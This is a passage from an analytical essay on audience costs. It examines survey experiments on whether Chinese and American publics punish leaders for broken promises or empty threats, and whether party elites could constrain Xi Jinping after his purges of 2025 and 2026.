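Li and Chen asked the respondents to explain their answers. Of the 256 people who disapproved of a broken promise and gave a usable reason, 158, or 62 per cent, mentioned China's international reputation and credibility. Another 19 per cent said that the mission's failure would harm China's interests, and 13 per cent said that China had a duty to help. In the control group, where China had made no promise, duty accounted for 58 per cent of the reasons and national interest for 28 per cent.

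These answers probably exaggerate how much the promise mattered. About 25 per cent of those who read about a broken promise disapproved, but roughly 16 per cent would have disapproved if China had simply stayed neutral. Around two-thirds of the critics would therefore have disapproved anyway. Many of them must have named reputation because the story gave them another complaint, so the reasons people gave do not necessarily explain the extra disapproval.

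Respondents' answers to a more general question also didn't match their reactions to a broken promise. When Li and Chen asked all respondents about national reputation, 78 per cent said that it was very important and that countries must honour their commitments. Another 17 per cent said it depended on the situation, and 5 per cent put national interests above everything else. Yet a broken promise turned fewer than one in ten against the government.

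### From disapproval to punishment

The respondents weren't typical of the Chinese population. They came from a marketing company's panel of 2.6 million people who had volunteered to take surveys online. In the first two waves, about 90 per cent had a college degree and about a quarter belonged to the Communist Party, both far above the national shares. Backing down raised disapproval by 10 points among graduates and 3.8 among people without a degree. But the survey included so few people without a degree that the true effect among them could be zero or well above 10 points.

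Some respondents may also have been afraid to criticise the government. This would distort the estimated audience cost less than the overall level of disapproval, because fear should affect the control group too. In the first two waves, 40.7 per cent of respondents said they disapproved of the government's actions, so many were willing to criticise it, at least over an imaginary crisis.

Expressing disapproval in a survey is very different from punishing a leader. In the first wave, Li and Chen asked the people who disapproved how they would express it, and gave them a short list of answers. About 52 per cent chose forwarding posts online, 23 per cent writing their own and 24 per cent doing nothing. In the third wave, respondents described in their own words what they would do if dissatisfied with foreign policy. The table shows the answers of the 427 who had disapproved of the government's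 conduct in the peacekeeping story.

| Response to dissatisfaction | Share of disapprovers |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 36% |
| Complain on social media | 23% |
| Discuss it with friends | 17% |
| Complain to the government | 14% |
| Say that the state is doing fine | 7% |
| Protest | 4% |

Even the last row may overstate the danger to the government, because the Chinese phrase Li and Chen quote for "protest" (提出抗议) means to lodge a protest, which need not involve going into the street. A broken promise would turn an extra 73 of every 1,000 citizens who hear of it against the government. If these shares also apply to those 73, about 17 would complain on social media, 10 would complain to the government and three would protest in some way.

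Chinese officials watch online opinion closely and worry that it could lead to unrest, so even a modest number of complaints might influence them. Li and Chen treat this as a possible way for citizens to punish leaders, but acknowledge that they don't know how leaders perceive or respond to public disapproval.

Li and Chen also looked for signs of how the party itself might react. In the first two waves, backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among party members and by 11 points among everyone else. They think this casts some doubt on the idea that insiders in a single-party regime hold their leaders to account, and suggest that members are cautious because their careers depend on personal and factional networks.

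The 4.7-point difference between party members and other citizens is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion. The control group contained only 161 party members, and if about 40 per cent of each group disapproved, as in the whole sample, the margin of error is about 10 points. Members might be as critical as other citizens, or more critical. In the third wave, 16 per cent of party members with degrees said they would complain to the government, the highest share among the larger groups, compared with about 10 per cent of non-members.

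Ordinary party members also have little in common with the officials who could remove a leader. Li and Chen cite an estimate that fewer than five hundred people choose China's top leaders, including the Central Committee, retired revolutionaries and senior officers. A schoolteacher who joined the party at university has no vote in that group and doesn't see its confidential information, so her opinion of a hypothetical invasion is weak evidence of what a Politburo member would do after a real broken promise.

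### Promising to stay out of a war

A pledge to send peacekeepers is a promise to act. The best-known test of a promise not to act is an experiment by Levy and colleagues, who recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. Respondents read about an invasion like the one in Tomz's experiment. The president either threatened to send forces or said the United States would stay out, and then either kept to that position or reversed it. About 370 people read each of the four versions below.

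| What the president said | What the president did | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The United States would send forces | Stayed out | 29% |
| The United States would send forces | Sent forces | 53% |
| The United States would stay out | Sent forces | 41% |

Approval was 22 points lower for a president who threatened to send forces and then stayed out than for one who promised to stay out and did. It was 12 points lower, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 19 points, for a president who promised to stay out and then sent forces than for one who threatened to send them and did. The difference between the two drops in approval was statistically significant.

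The 12-point gap may overstate the audience cost, because it comes from a comparison with a president who carried out a threat rather than one who had said nothing. Respondents may have rewarded that president for consistency. If 47 per cent would have approved of a president who sent forces after staying silent, breaking the promise would have lowered approval by 6 points, and the other 6 would have been a reward for carrying out the threat.

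Levy and colleagues also asked respondents what they inferred from the president's conduct. After an empty threat, three shares each rose by more than 30 percentage points: those who thought the president incompetent, those who thought the country's reputation had suffered, and those who expected foreigners to doubt American threats and promises in future. After a broken promise to stay out, respondents expected about as large a loss of credibility, but the share who thought the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, and there was little sign of wider concern about reputation.

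Respondents thus expected both presidents to lose credibility abroad, but they punished the broken promise about half as much as the failed threat. Perceived competence might explain the difference. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes research conducted with Nicholas Sambanis which found that domestic audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about reputation. A leader who makes a threat and retreats has visibly miscalculated, while one who promises to stay out of a conflict and later fights may just have been responding to events.

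Levy and colleagues found some support for that last possibility. Respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had received new information after a broken promise to stay out than after an empty threat. When the president cited such information and military experts agreed, respondents barely punished the broken promise. People may also have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", and so seen little contradiction.

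Kai Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017) also reported punishment for backing in, or breaking a promise to stay out, and some later authors use its term for this. But Takei and Paolino repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment in July and August 2021 and found a cost only for empty threats (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). Respondents supported a president who broke such a promise at least as much as one who behaved consistently.

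They suggest that earlier research may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that its importance depends on the time and context. The cost may also exist but be small. A true cost of about 5 points would fall within the range that Levy and colleagues reported, and a second survey of similar size could easily fail to detect it. In both experiments, Americans punished an abandoned threat more reliably than a broken promise not to fight.

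Chinese citizens might punish broken promises more or less than Americans do. Their government regularly presents China as a peaceful power that doesn't interfere in other countries, which could make unexpected aggression look more hypocritical. But Li and Chen's respondents seemed to like displays of military force, and a leader who broke a promise by using force would provide one.

Han and Fu's *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In* describes an experiment in which Chinese respondents read about territorial disputes where the government either fails to carry out a threat or escalates after promising restraint. Some respondents also read an excuse. The excuses for escalating are that foreign powers have become involved or that the other side has betrayed China's trust, both common themes in Chinese diplomacy. Han and Fu expect the public to disapprove of both kinds of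 inconsistency, but their conference abstract reports no results.

For now, the American ratio is a rough guide. If Chinese citizens punished a broken promise of restraint about half as much as an empty threat, disapproval would rise by 6 or 7 points. If they reacted like the Americans surveyed in 2021, it wouldn't rise at all. Neither result would worry a secure leader much. In a territorial dispute, many citizens also have a reason to welcome the broken promise.

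### When people want what the promise forbids

How people feel about a broken promise depends partly on whether they wanted the government to keep it. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tried to separate this policy preference from a dislike of inconsistency by surveying about 3,500 Americans. They read that a fictional American maker of metal brackets was losing customers to a cheaper European rival, and that the president restricted imports to protect jobs. Some also read that the restrictions violated free-trade agreements, which are promises not to put up certain trade barriers, and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization.

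Among respondents who read no argument against the restrictions, 68.8 per cent approved of the president's decision, compared with 58.0 per cent of those who read about the agreements. This difference of 10.8 points is close to the drop in approval that Levy and colleagues found for breaking a promise to stay out of a war. Chaudoin then divided the respondents by their views on trade.

| Respondents' view of free trade | Approval without mention of the agreements | Approval after reading about the agreements | Change in points |
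|---|---|---|---|
| Government should encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |
| Government should discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |

The published version, Chaudoin (2014), concludes that only people with no opinion on trade react to learning that their leader has broken a trade agreement. People who favour free trade already have a reason to object to the trade restrictions that break the agreement, and people who oppose free trade like the restrictions too much to care about the agreement.

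That conclusion is stronger than the table alone can support. The falls in the first and last rows could be due to chance. The fall in the middle row narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and the difference between it and the other two could also be due to chance. A follow-up experiment helps Chaudoin's case. Before reading the story, half of the respondents answered questions that linked foreign trade to unemployment. Among them, learning about the agreements lowered approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points among the others.

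The table gives much clearer evidence that policy matters more than consistency. Even after learning that the president had broken the agreements, 88.9 per cent of people who wanted less trade approved, compared with only 57.6 per cent of free-trade supporters who had read nothing about the agreements. Respondents' views on trade explained about eleven times as much of the variation in approval as which arguments they had read.

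People may have reacted to the agreements partly for reasons other than broken promises. Approval also fell by 7.6 points among people with no opinion on trade after they read a vague statement that the restrictions would do more harm than good, though that fall could be due to chance. In another survey of about 500 people, Chaudoin varied the reason given for respecting the agreements. Approval fell by 10 to 12 points whether the reason was that the restrictions would break a promise, provoke European retaliation or violate international law. Fear of retaliation would deter a government even if nobody minded broken promises.

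*Trade Rage*, which reports experiments from early 2019, found that policy preferences can outweigh a desire for consistency for threats too. Americans disapproved when a president threatened to raise tariffs, but they generally supported backing down. The United States had then been in a costly trade war with China for just over a year, so many respondents probably had reason to prefer an empty threat to one the president carried out.

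Chaudoin gives a human-rights example from Kenya, whose government joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, exposing Kenyans to prosecution for crimes against humanity. After the violence that followed the 2007 election, the court pursued six prominent suspects from both sides. In a January 2012 poll, 82 per cent of respondents in the western region of Nyanza were happy about this, compared with only 44 per cent in the Central region, where some of the suspects were popular. The poll didn't cover Kenya's promise to the court, but since the same treaty applied in both regions, loyalty to politicians would explain the difference much better than respect for treaties would.

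These findings suggest that a Chinese leader's promise creates the largest audience cost when few people have strong views about what it forbids. That may be why a broken promise about peacekeepers mattered to Li and Chen's respondents. But people without strong views are also unlikely to make an effort to complain. The citizens most willing to act will usually be those who care about the policy, and they will judge the leader mainly by whether they wanted the promise broken.

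### Promises that have to last for years

All these experiments make a breach easy to notice. Respondents read about the commitment and the contrary action within minutes of each other, with no censor or government spokesman in between. The results therefore measure how people react once they know about a broken promise. Estimating how likely they are to find out requires other evidence.

People also forget quickly. Chaudoin's survey took under ten minutes on average. At the end, respondents tried to pick from a list the argument they had read against import restrictions, and a third of those who had read about the trade agreements chose wrongly. A government that breaks a promise after five years can expect most citizens to have forgotten it, unless someone has a reason to remind them and is free to do so.

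The wording of a promise may matter too. Levy and colleagues note that it makes a difference whether a leader rules out intervention only for now, without qualification, or forever, but their experiment tested only a plain statement that the country would stay out. Citizens might punish a leader considerably more for breaking an absolute promise.

A pledge not to develop a weapon also differs from a promise to stay out of a war in how a breach affects citizens. Sending an army abroad puts soldiers in danger and can quickly become unpopular. Building a weapon in secret may do citizens no harm that they can see, and they may feel safer when they learn of it. None of the experiments described by Levy and colleagues, Li and Chen, or Chaudoin tested reactions to a breach of this kind. Their results give a foreign government some reason to think Chinese citizens would mind if Beijing failed to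 send troops it had promised, but much less reason to think they would mind if it built a weapon it had promised not to build.

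## Whether anyone in the Chinese Communist Party could punish Xi Jinping

If ordinary citizens would barely react to a broken promise of restraint, any punishment would have to come from the few hundred officials who choose China's leaders. These officials are less able to punish a leader who personally controls the security services and whose favour determines who holds high office. Those two powers distinguish personalist regimes from single-party ones. China's leaders mostly lacked them in the 1990s and 2000s, but Xi Jinping has largely acquired both.

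### What officials could do before Xi

Formally, the party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, elects the general secretary, the Politburo and the Politburo's Standing Committee. But the top leaders appoint the Central Committee's members to their jobs as provincial party secretaries, ministers and generals. The political scientist Susan Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, calls this "reciprocal accountability", since each side can end the other's career. She compares it to the relationship between the pope and the College of Cardinals, except that Central Committee members serve at the pleasure of the general secretary and the Standing Committee. A cardinal keeps his vote in papal elections until he is 80, whatever the pope thinks of him.

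The Central Committee is also badly equipped to supervise anyone. It met only seven times in the five years before Shirk wrote, it works in secret, and it has no committees of its own. Still, its members had some say in who led them, because they took part in straw polls before the formal vote in 2007 and 2012. The results were secret and only advisory, and a group of current and retired leaders made the final choice, but many people believe Xi became Hu Jintao's successor because he beat Li Keqiang in the 2007 poll.

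The leaders of that period also lacked full control of the security services. Joseph Fewsmith's *Balances, Norms and Institutions* (2021) describes how Jiang Zemin, general secretary from 1989 to 2002, at first had little support in the army because two brothers with long careers there excluded him until Deng Xiaoping purged them. Jiang later promoted his own generals to run the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. His successor, Hu, never managed to appoint one of his own followers as its vice-chairman in ten years as general secretary.

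A leader in Hu Jintao's position looked fairly easy to remove, but nobody tried. Hua Guofeng, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, the three party leaders who lost office after Mao's death, were forced out by Deng Xiaoping and other veterans of the revolution, not by a revolt in the Central Committee. Deng could give orders without holding the top post. He died in 1997, and nobody outside office has had comparable standing since.

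Senior officials once held a leader to a commitment in roughly the way audience-cost theory describes. Deng had chosen Hu Jintao to succeed Jiang, and the Standing Committee had privately approved the choice. When Jiang pushed a rival, Qiao Shi, into retirement in 1997, Qiao told high-level party members that Hu had been chosen. Fewsmith thinks Jiang could not reverse the choice once they knew, even though he may have preferred his aide Zeng Qinghong. Jiang handed over the party leadership in 2002, but he first put more of his protégés on an enlarged Standing Committee, and he kept command of the military until 2004. The officials Qiao told had a large personal stake in the succession, and they would have much less at stake in a promise to a foreign government.

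### How Xi took control of security and appointments

| | Under Hu Jintao | Under Xi Jinping |
|---|---|---|
| Paramilitary police | Military commission and cabinet share control | Military commission, which Xi chairs, has sole control |
| Military vice-chairmen | Jiang's appointees | Xi appoints and removes them |
| Nominations for the Politburo | Straw polls, then a choice by current and retired leaders | Interviews with officials, which replaced the polls in 2017 |
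| Successor | Chosen five years ahead | None |

Xi built this position mainly through an anti-corruption campaign. By late 2017 the party's discipline commission had punished almost 1.4 million members, and Xi had accused six powerful politicians and generals of plotting to seize power. Shirk reports that Xi handles internal security directly, which makes a coup less likely. She quotes the military specialist Tai Ming Cheung, who thinks Xi controls the army more fully than any earlier party leader, including Mao, who had to share power with marshals from the revolution.

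At the 2017 party congress, Xi broke with precedent by naming no successor. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. The limit had never applied to Xi's more powerful posts as party leader and military chairman. Hu Jintao's advisers had hoped Hu would add a term limit for the general secretary to the party's constitution, but he never did. Abolishing the presidential limit still mattered because it showed every ambitious official that Xi intended to stay.

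Xi still made some concessions in 2017. He applied the customary retirement age of 68, even though it forced out his close ally Wang Qishan, and he left people associated with Jiang and Hu on the Standing Committee. He made far fewer concessions at the next congress, in October 2022. Xi took a third term at 69, while Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Standing Committee at 67. Hu Chunhua, once a likely successor, lost his Politburo seat. Three of the four newcomers to the Standing Committee had previously worked directly under Xi. A month later, unusually widespread protests broke out against his zero-COVID policy. He then abandoned it, which led some observers to ask whether he was losing control. ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023) argued that his gains at the congress still put him in a strong position to survive such setbacks.

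### The purges of 2025 and 2026

Xi then turned on people he had promoted himself. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the military commission, and Miao Hua, who had run its political work. In January 2026 it announced investigations into the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli, as CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reports. The legislature's leaders removed both men from the state's version of the commission in August. That left two of the original seven members active, including Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

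On 21 September the Politburo approved the commission's reports on Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and the party expelled both generals (Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). The charges included disloyalty, dereliction of duty and corruption, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026), which describes Zhang as a close ally of Xi.

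The 2022 congress elected 205 full members to the Central Committee, but only 162 full members attended the committee's meeting from 26 to 29 October. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), which summarises a report in The Diplomat, counts 37 full members and 15 alternates removed since 2022. Nearly 20 more full members were absent, although only three of them were formally under investigation. Those present "fully affirmed" the Politburo's work, according to the meeting's official statement, Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

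The meeting promoted Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the military commission, to the Politburo. Zhang also helps to run the commission's internal discipline body, according to Wu's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Less than a month later, the party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, its secretary in Shanghai and a Politburo member. Observers had seen Chen as a possible member of the next Standing Committee. He is the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to fall, after He Weidong, Ma Xingrui and Zhang Youxia, and nobody outside knows what he did, according to Bill Bishop's *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026). Shanghai's other leaders responded by pledging loyalty to Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026).

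The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, and Wu reports that observers widely expect Xi to secure a fourth five-year term. The party has begun choosing the 2,360 delegates who will elect the next Central Committee. The rules in Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026) require over 15 per cent more candidates than seats, so more than 350 candidates will lose. But the party's personnel officials have told local organisations to put political standards first and examine each candidate's political stance, so party members will be choosing among people the organisation has already approved.

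Xi's rule has both defining features of a personalist regime to a large degree. He commands the armed forces and the paramilitary police, and even a long association with him no longer protects an official. He does not appoint every senior official himself, which would be unworkable in a country of China's size.

### Why the party did not stop him

Shirk argues that the constraints the party placed on its leaders after Mao were real but too weak. The retirement rules for top leaders were unwritten, and leaders changed them to get rid of rivals. In 1997 Jiang forced Qiao out by setting a retirement age of 70 for the Politburo, then exempted himself at 71. In 2002 the age fell to 68, which removed the popular Li Ruihuan. No court or legislature could enforce the rules against the party's leader. Collective leadership had also performed badly under Hu. Standing Committee members avoided questioning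 one another's decisions, and corruption spread through the government and the army. By 2012 many officials wanted a stronger leader.

Fewsmith doubts that the constraints were ever institutions. In his account, leaders before Xi were constrained by informal balances of power, which shifted whenever somebody died or lost power, and by norms, which a leader could bend. He points out that the political scientist Milan Svolik, writing while Xi was still heir apparent, expected Xi to serve no more than two terms and to answer to institutions within the party. A specialist in authoritarian politics thus overestimated how much the party could constrain its next leader, and foreign governments could make the same mistake.

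Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) puts more weight on the kind of people leaders choose. Shih argues that after the disastrous Great Leap Forward, Mao protected himself by purging powerful colleagues and promoting officials who could not threaten him. Some had tainted political records, and others had little experience or support of their own. This practice left later generations of leaders with weaker networks, and Xi met little resistance when he began to concentrate power.

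Some of Xi's appointments are consistent with a preference for weak officials. Li Qiang became premier in 2023 without ever having worked in the central government, so he had no established following in Beijing. Zhang Shengmin made his career in political work and discipline and has not commanded a large fighting force. But old colleagues whom a leader trusts often have no other patron, so it is hard to tell whether Xi chose these men because they were weak or because they were friends. The purge of He Weidong and Miao Hua suggests that neither kind of choice has made Xi feel safe.

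Joseph Torigian questions whether rules decided leadership struggles even when leaders were weaker than Xi. His book on the Soviet Union and China covers the arrest of the Gang of Four, the radical faction around Mao's widow, in October 1976. The four had seats in the Politburo, but instead of trying to outvote them there, their opponents used the unit that guarded the leadership to arrest them, and the Politburo approved it afterwards. Hua Guofeng, who led the operation, held every top post in the country but still lost power to Deng within a few years, because Deng had far greater prestige among the veterans. Brookings' *Global China domestic politics and foreign policy* summarises Torigian's view that Xi draws on his formal authority and on weak institutions, but also on norms of obedience and on party officials' fear that any struggle at the top would bring instability.

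The three accounts differ on whether officials could hold a leader to his promises. If Shirk is right, they could in the 2000s and might do so again if collective leadership returned. She thinks collective leadership could return because Deng's warnings against concentrated power give unhappy officials something to rally around. If Shih is right, changing the rules would not be enough, because officials would also need independent support. If Torigian is right, even a leader with strong colleagues could not predict whether breaking a promise would bring him down, because so much would depend on the loyalty of whoever commanded the guards.

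All three are consistent with a fact that is hard for the elite argument to explain, which is that Xi publicly set aside term limits and retirement ages between 2017 and 2022 and nobody stopped him. Those rules protected officials' own careers, and Shirk says that Chinese politicians value them for that reason. Officials who could not defend rules that benefited them directly are unlikely to defend a promise that mainly benefits a foreign state.

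### Foreign policy as a charge against a leader

Chinese leaders have sometimes suffered at home for their dealings with foreigners, though usually for being too friendly. Hu Yaobang's warmth towards Japan was a minor charge against him in 1987. In May 1989 Zhao Ziyang told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the party still referred its most important decisions to Deng. Party elders took this as an attempt to blame Deng for the crisis over the student protests, and when they removed Zhao they held this disloyalty against him, rather than his dealings with Gorbachev.

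Premier Zhu Rongji came closer to being punished for a foreign policy decision. In April 1999 he went to Washington with large concessions on China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO). President Bill Clinton turned down the deal, and American officials published what Zhu had offered. Critics in Beijing accused him of giving away too much, and the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade a month later weakened his position further. But China joined the WTO in 2001, and Zhu stayed in office until 2003. His critics objected to the promises themselves. Punishing a leader for conceding too much may make him slower to promise restraint, but it gives him no reason to keep a promise he has already made.

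Xi has changed course abroad several times without any visible penalty. In *The Four Seasons of Xi's Foreign Policy*, Jonathan Czin divides his rule into three phases that alternate between taking the initiative and reacting to others. Inkstick's *Chinese Foreign Policy Under Xi No Longer Biding Time* describes how, after years of official hostility to the United States, Xi softened his tone and the Chinese media quickly began to stress cooperation. The article treats the speed of the change as a sign of his power, since a leader with credible rivals would have had to worry about those rivals exploiting the reversal.

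Torigian recounts in Brookings' *Elite politics and foreign policy in China from Mao to Xi* that in the summer of 2018, rumours in Beijing led foreign observers to suggest that the trade war with the United States had weakened Xi's authority. He adds that good information on such matters is sparse. Xi may have faced sharp private criticism that year, but he still took a third term in 2022.

Colleagues did not accuse a leader of breaking his word to a foreign government in any of these cases. That doesn't prove they would tolerate a broken promise, since a leader who feared their reaction would have avoided breaking one. But since 2018 Xi has had less and less reason to expect strong objections from anyone.

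### Informal limits on Xi

Some evidence suggests that Xi still has to take other officials into account. Shirk thought Xi might have made concessions in 2017 to protect himself against a backlash from officials who had lost patronage and security. Her later essay *Xi Jinping's Overconcentration of Power* describes members of the elite as frustrated by his overreach and his refusal to share power. Zhang Youxia's fall left the armed forces without a representative on the Politburo until Zhang Shengmin's promotion in October 2026, so Xi may feel that he cannot leave such a large interest group unrepresented for long.

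Elite insiders are also the people autocrats have most reason to fear. Shirk cites Svolik's finding that insiders removed two-thirds of the authoritarian rulers deposed between 1946 and 2008. Because the figure covers only rulers who were deposed, it can't show whether Xi is in danger, but it helps explain why he acts as though he might be. The party requires all its members to watch a documentary that blames the Soviet collapse on leaders such as Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin and claims that ordinary people remained loyal.

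The purges could even make officials more willing to act. In the earlier stag-hunt example, success was worth 10 to an official, failure −30 and lying low a safe 6, so the official needed a 0.9 chance that others would join. Four of the 24 members of the 2022 Politburo have now fallen, or one in six. If an official who lies low has a one-in-six chance of being purged, which also costs 30, then lying low is worth

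(5/6 × 6) − (1/6 × 30) = 0,

and the official needs only a 0.75 chance that others will join.

That is still difficult, and the purges have probably made it more so. They removed generals whose troops a plot would need and gave everyone else a reason not to discuss one. Xi has also revived the Maoist practice of making senior officials criticise themselves and pledge loyalty in front of their colleagues, which Shirk thinks makes it harder for them to organise against him. Purges also frighten officials more when they don't know how to avoid them. Bishop's remark that nobody knows what got Chen into trouble suggests that this has become hard to work out, at least for outsiders.

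The 2017 evidence is weaker now because Xi dropped most of those concessions in 2022. There is still good evidence that Xi worries about the elite and that some of its members resent him. The evidence that they could remove him is much weaker, and the evidence that they would do so over a promise to foreigners is weaker still. An informal limit may well stop Xi from neglecting the army or ruining the economy, but it would not be an audience cost, which is a penalty for breaking a public commitment.

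### If China counts as a personalist regime

The statistical case for elite punishment classifies China as a single-party regime. If China were reclassified as personalist, the credibility advantage Weeks found for single-party regimes would no longer apply to it. Her general argument would still hold, but it would no longer be a reason to believe China.

The change would ideally be measured by degree, because regimes rarely move from one category to the other overnight. For *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built a numerical index of personalism from eight indicators, including control of the security services and of appointments. Their data start in 1946 and end in 2010, two years before Xi took over. Shirk and Fewsmith, both writing before the 2022 congress and the purge of the generals, judge that power is more personal under Xi than under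 any leader since Mao.

In the earlier worked example, the leader kept the promise because an expected loss of 11.2 outweighed a gain of 10. If control of the security services cuts the chance of punishment after exposure from 0.4 to 0.05, the expected loss falls to 1.4 and the leader breaks the promise. A ruler who has made many enemies may face prison or worse if he loses power, so the loss could be 160 instead of 40. That raises the expected loss to 5.6, but the leader still breaks the promise because the gain is 10.

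Because power is concentrated in Xi, foreigners would blame him personally for a broken international promise, as McGillivray and Smith's argument requires, and they might well give a successor a fresh start. Chinese officials would then have more to gain from replacing Xi than they would have had from replacing Hu, but they are now much less able to replace their leader.

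## Whether foreigners believe that an autocrat would be punished

The risk that a leader will be punished at home for breaking a promise makes the promise more credible abroad only if foreign governments recognize that risk, and they may misjudge it. Officials in Washington might wrongly think that Xi Jinping can safely break his word, or trust him too much because they overestimate what party elders or angry crowds can do to him.

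### What Americans expect of a dictator's public

In Tomz's experiment, Americans judged their own president. Takei and colleagues adapted it by asking 1,404 Americans in October 2025 to guess how people in another country would judge their own leader.

Respondents read about a crisis in 2035 over an American military base in Country B. The leader of neighbouring Country A either threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat. The United States then said it would keep the base, and Country A took no military action. About half of the respondents read that a dictator led Country A, and the rest read that it had an elected government.

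Respondents first estimated how likely an attack was if the Americans stayed. After learning how the crisis ended, they said whether the people of Country A would approve of their leader's conduct.

| Effect of the threat, in percentage points | Democracy | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share who thought an attack likely | 21.8 | 23.7 |
| Fall in expected approval once the leader did nothing | 27.1 | 30.0 |

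Neither difference between the two regimes was statistically significant, but Americans may still see one. The margin of error on the gap in approval is about 10 points, so they might expect up to 7 points more disapproval in a democracy or up to 13 points more in a dictatorship.

Takei and colleagues conclude that democratic and autocratic leaders can both tie their hands effectively. Their results don't quite show this, because the researchers asked respondents about disapproval, not about what would happen to the leader. Respondents may have thought that a dictator's subjects would be as annoyed as voters but unable to act on it. If so, we might expect them to have found the dictator's threat less believable, and they didn't. But a threat can also make an attack seem likelier simply by showing that the leader is considering one.

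Respondents may also have been describing their own feelings. The research described on Duck of Minerva found that Americans disapprove of even foreign leaders who back down from threats, and they may assume that everyone else does too. In Li and Chen's survey, an empty threat lowered Chinese citizens' approval of their government by about 4 points, far less than the 30 points that Americans expected in a dictatorship. The two scenarios differed a good deal, so the comparison is rough, but Americans may overestimate how much an autocrat's public minds empty threats.

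The respondents were ordinary citizens, but officials decide whether to rely on a foreign promise. Takei and colleagues chose citizens partly because surveys of officials are usually too small to detect modest effects. They also cite evidence that the two groups reason alike. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) compared members of the American public with members of Israel's parliament. The two groups interpreted costly signals similarly, and both saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies. Officials may therefore take an autocrat's threats seriously without expecting anyone to punish him for bluffing.

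Respondents also didn't know which country it was, only that a dictator ran it. They could not tell whether the leader answered to a politburo or had purged it, the distinction that matters most in Weeks's argument. An American official thinking about China would know about Xi's control of the army and the fall of his generals.

Finally, the experiment concerned a threat rather than a promise. Nobody seems to have asked foreigners whether Chinese citizens or officials would punish Xi for building a weapon he had promised not to build. Since even Americans don't reliably punish their own leaders for breaking promises of restraint, foreigners have little reason to expect the Chinese to do so.

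### How governments have read one another

Historians have mostly studied how autocrats interpreted public opinion in democracies. Trachtenberg argued that autocrats generally ignored it, and Snyder and Borghard suspected the same. Slantchev replied in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* that the evidence for this is thin.

In 1878 Britain threatened Russia with war over Russia's gains from the Ottoman Empire. The Russian ambassador in London, Pyotr Shuvalov, advised his government not to be provoked by warlike British speeches and public opinion. Trachtenberg took this as a sign that British opinion didn't affect Russian calculations. Slantchev points out that Shuvalov could have urged calm while believing that the British public made compromise difficult for its government.

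Before the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko warned Khrushchev that missiles in Cuba would cause serious political trouble for the American president. Khrushchev apparently took little interest. Slantchev thinks Trachtenberg is inconsistent in relying on Shuvalov's view while dismissing Gromyko's. The episode also suggests that experts' understanding of another country's politics is of little use if their leader doesn't listen to them.

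Slantchev thinks China did understand Nehru's position before the 1962 war. In his account, Beijing concluded that the outcry over Nehru's published letters had committed him to making no concessions, and then attacked to show India that its policy was foolish. If he is right, war became more likely because China recognised that Nehru could not back down.

The opposite case, in which a democracy assesses an autocrat, is more relevant to China's promises. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union pressed the Western powers to leave West Berlin. They used statistical methods to compare what Soviet leaders said and did with how the White House judged their resolve. Actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones.

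If the White House had been thinking about audience costs, one would expect it to have given Khrushchev's public statements more weight than his private ones, since a Soviet audience could hold him only to what he said in public. His colleagues could remove him, and did in 1964, yet that risk seems to have added little to the credibility of his public statements. Katagiri and Min offer another explanation, that public statements contained more noise and private messages were more precise. The documents suggest that his public commitments had no great advantage over private messages to diplomats, but given this other explanation, they don't show that American officials thought he was politically safe at home.

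Existing beliefs also affect how governments interpret signals. Yarhi-Milo studied assessments of Soviet intentions and proposed a "selective attention thesis", which says that decision-makers and intelligence services filter the signals they receive. Takei and colleagues cite Yarhi-Milo's later finding that experienced leaders rely more on their own beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. A president who already thinks Xi is dishonest is unlikely to change his mind when an adviser describes discontent in the Central Committee.

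### How Chinese public anger looks from abroad

Chinese diplomats often tell foreigners that public opinion limits how far they can compromise. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports a 2022 experiment on whether foreign publics believe this. The experiment collected 10,852 responses in 11 Indo-Pacific countries, including Japan, Vietnam, India and Australia.

Respondents first read about an accidental collision at sea, or a border clash in the Indian and Kazakh versions, that the two governments were handling in secret. China privately threatened military force and economic punishment. Respondents estimated how likely China was to carry out each threat and how likely it was to eventually back down. The average estimate for military force ranged from just under 60 per cent in India and Kazakhstan to around 70 per cent in Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand.

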